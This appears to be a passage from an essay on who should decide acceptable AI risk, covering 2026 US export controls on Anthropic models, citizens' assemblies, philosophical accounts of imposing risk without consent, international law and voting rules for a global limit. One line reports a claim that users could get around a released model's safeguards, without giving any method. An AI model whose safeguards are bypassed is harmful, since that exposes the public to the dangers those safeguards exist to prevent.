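In practice, a few companies and the US government make most of the important decisions. Anthropic postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. The company did this on its own initiative, not in response to an incident (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). It will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve the next one. The postponement shows that a developer can give up time in a close race. But no outsider could have ordered it, and none can prevent Anthropic from choosing differently next time.

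The US government's role grew quickly during 2026. On 2 June, President Trump ordered officials to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to their most powerful models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The order stated that it did not authorise compulsory licensing.

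Ten days later, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, by imposing export controls on them. Politico's *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) describes the preceding day. Fable had been public for two days when Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told the White House that users could get around its safeguards. Amazon is an investor in Anthropic, and a person familiar with Amazon's discussions said the administration had asked for its opinion. Officials tried to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily, then imposed the controls. An official quoted in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) blamed Anthropic's response to the government's concerns. The department lifted the controls on 30 June after a review, according to *Trump administration lifts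 Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026).

OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. The administration approved a broad launch in July and reportedly finished its framework in August, but Conner (2026) found in *The Many Open Questions* that the framework was still unpublished in mid-October.

These events show that a government can act within days, much faster than a legislature. It can also use intelligence that companies lack. But the administration published no standard for how much risk was too much, so outsiders cannot tell whether it treated both companies by the same standard. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, points out that officials could secretly give early access to one political party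 and not the other, or favour a company in which the president's family had invested. It concedes that restricting Mythos may have been legitimate. It recommends that Congress allow temporary restrictions, provided the government discloses them and courts, and perhaps Congress, can overturn them.

### Ways to involve the public

Before the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted its safety goals, it held two workshops in 1981 and asked for written comments on its drafts. People from industry, public interest groups and universities took part. The process exposed the proposals to informed criticism, but it mainly reached people who already followed the subject, and the commissioners were free to ignore what they heard.

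South Korea tried a more representative method in 2017, when its government had to decide whether to finish two partly built nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. Organisers surveyed about 20,000 people and selected 500 who resembled the population. Of these, 471 studied arguments from both sides for a month and then met for three days. Support for finishing the reactors rose from 37 to 60 per cent, mostly because undecided participants made up their minds. A narrower majority wanted the country to rely less on nuclear power in the long run. The government accepted the verdict on the reactors.

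A French citizens' assembly on climate had less success. Its 150 members, chosen by lot, proposed 149 measures in 2020. President Macron had promised to pass their proposals on "without filter", but he rejected some and his government weakened others. The members later gave the government's response an average of 3.3 out of 10.

The Korean case is good evidence that ordinary people can decide a technical question about a dangerous technology when they have time, balanced information and a clear choice. Choosing between a limit of 1 in a million and one of 1 in 100 million would be much harder. An assembly on AI would probably do better with concrete options, such as releasing a model now, restricting it to vetted users or waiting a year. It would also have to finish before the decision was due, so it would be better suited to setting a general policy than to deciding on a single launch.

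Neither assembly gave people abroad a say. In 2021, a Global Assembly brought together 100 people chosen by lottery from around the world to advise the UN climate summit. It showed that a global assembly is possible, but negotiators had no duty to follow its advice.

### Is it wrong to impose a risk without consent?

Suppose an American company releases an AI model that raises a Malawian farmer's yearly chance of death by 1 in a million. She has no vote in American elections, has never used an AI model, and lives in a country with no frontier AI developer.

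One view is that everyone has a right not to be exposed to danger without agreeing to it. This explains why the farmer's consent matters, and it means the company wrongs her even if no harm follows, just as someone who secretly plays Russian roulette with a sleeping stranger wrongs the stranger even if the gun does not fire. But if the right covers every risk, it forbids her neighbours from driving past her house without her consent. If it covers only risks above a certain size, somebody has to choose the size, which is the problem the right was supposed to solve. Robert Nozick considered letting people impose some risks if they paid compensation, but nobody could compensate the victims of extinction.

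The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson starts from the same right but allows exceptions. In a 2003 article, he argued that exposing someone to a risk is acceptable if the exposure is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Road traffic can qualify because drivers endanger one another and all get to travel. In *The Ethics of Risk* (2013), Hansson added that the people exposed should have as much influence over the risk as they can without losing the benefits that justify it.

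The release probably fails Hansson's test in the farmer's case. She might benefit if AI helps researchers find a better malaria drug that reaches her village. But most of the profits go abroad, she imposes no similar risk on Californians, and she has no influence over the release. Unlike an absolute right, this test shows what would improve matters, such as sharing the benefits and giving her country a say. But it doesn't specify what counts as an advantage. AI might leave her better off than she would be without it, but worse off than if the same AI were developed more slowly.

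Contractualists, who follow the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, ask whether anyone could reasonably reject a principle that permitted the release. They compare one person's complaint with another's instead of adding up everyone's gains and losses, so making homework slightly easier for a million people cannot outweigh one person's death. They disagree among themselves about whether to judge complaints before or after the outcome is known.

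Johann Frick gave an example in 2015. A virus will kill a million children unless a government vaccinates them. One vaccine is certain to save every child but will leave each with a paralysed leg. The other gives each child a 999 in 1,000 chance of full protection and a 1 in 1,000 chance of death:

1,000,000 × 1/1,000 = 1,000 expected deaths

The second vaccine is better for every child when judged beforehand (*ex ante*), since most parents would accept a 1 in 1,000 risk of death to save the use of their child's leg. But judged afterwards (*ex post*), about 1,000 children will have died so that others could keep the use of a leg, and those who died have the strongest complaint. Frick defends the *ex ante* approach.

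On the *ex ante* view, the farmer has no complaint if the release also brings a drug that cuts her yearly risk of death by 2 in a million. If she gets nothing, she has a small complaint, which the company must weigh against what each of its users gains. On the *ex post* view, the company must imagine justifying the release to her after a catastrophe has begun to kill her, and hardly any benefit to a user would be enough to justify it. Applied strictly, the *ex post* view would also forbid air travel, because plane crashes occasionally kill people on the ground who have never flown.

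Some *ex post* contractualists avoid that result by discounting a complaint by the chance that *anyone* will suffer the harm. If 8 billion people each faced a separate 1 in a million risk of death, about 8,000 would die, so someone would almost certainly have a full complaint. If everyone would either die together or survive, the chance of any victim would be only 1 in a million, and the complaint would almost disappear. Strangely, a rule meant to protect individual victims would then make it easier to justify risking everyone's life at once than to justify scattered deaths. The rule needs an additional principle about catastrophe before anyone can sensibly apply it to AI.

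### What governments owe people in other countries

A farmer in another country cannot vote in the United States, but her government can make claims under international law. In 1941, an arbitration tribunal held Canada responsible for fumes from a smelter at Trail, British Columbia, that had damaged crops in Washington State. International courts have since recognised a general duty to prevent significant harm across borders.

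In 2001, the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out what this duty involves for hazardous activities, expressly including those with a low probability of disastrous harm. Under its articles, a government should authorise such activities in advance, assess their dangers, and notify and consult the countries likely to suffer. It should also inform the people who may be affected and find out their views. The affected countries have no veto. If consultations fail, the government may let the activity go ahead, though it must take their interests into account.

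The standard is due diligence, which requires a government to make a serious effort to prevent harm but not to succeed. If the United States tested frontier models carefully and required strong safeguards, it might have met its duty even if a disaster followed. More dangerous activities call for greater care. In a 2025 opinion on climate change, the International Court of Justice called the standard stringent and said that governments must regulate private companies as well as their own conduct.

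Malawi would still struggle to use these rules. The Commission's articles are not a treaty, and they cover only harm through an activity's "physical consequences". It is unclear whether that includes a pathogen that a terrorist in a third country made with an American model's help. And the International Court can decide a dispute only if both countries accept its authority.

The law on space objects is stricter. Under a 1972 convention, a country that launches an object must pay for any damage the object does on the ground, however careful the country was. The rule covers private launches too, so governments have a reason to supervise them. In 1978, a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor broke up over northern Canada. Canada claimed about C$6 million for the search and clean-up, and the Soviet Union paid C$3 million in 1981.

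Under a similar rule for AI, Malawi would not have to prove that the United States had been careless, but it would still have to prove that a particular model contributed to the harm, which is harder than identifying the owner of a fallen satellite. Strict liability would work best for disasters that are large but survivable. No one could collect compensation after extinction, and a government that expects to be unable to pay for the worst outcomes has less reason to prevent them.

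### Could the world agree on a limit?

Several proposals would give other countries more influence. The most prominent is the "Manchester Compact", which Britain hopes to agree during its presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four aims:

- People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.
- Developers report risks and incidents to governments and the public.
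- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

These aims concern control and openness, and none limits the chance of a catastrophe. Britain's AI Security Institute will propose more detailed standards, but it has warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and may not work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Malawi is not in the G20 and would be represented only through the African Union.

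Other proposals go further. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, complained in September that a few men control AI with almost no limits on their power. He wants countries to agree on red lines (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*). In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) calls for a ban on superintelligence. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that domestic regulation of the pace of AI development may have to come before an international agreement.

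The main objection to giving everyone at risk a say is that it could block every technology. Suppose that all 193 members of the United Nations had a veto, and that each had an independent 1 per cent chance of rejecting something worth having. The chance of at least one veto would be:

1 − 0.99¹⁹³ ≈ 86 per cent

This is a decisive objection to a universal veto, but letting each developer decide alone has the opposite fault. If five developers each had an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging a dangerous model to be safe, the chance that at least one would release it is:

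1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41 per cent

The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse, because the most optimistic developer decides for everyone.

Voting rules can avoid both extremes. Under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, governments try to reach consensus on tightening the limits on chemicals the treaty already covers. If they fail, a two-thirds majority can bind every member, as long as it includes a majority of developing countries and a majority of the others. A similar rule for AI would give Malawi a vote without a veto. Countries could still refuse to join. The protocol discouraged this by restricting trade with non-members, but restricting trade with the countries that lead in AI would be much harder. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) concludes that Britain's plan needs the support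 of both the United States and China. The two governments have taken a small step by agreeing to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents.
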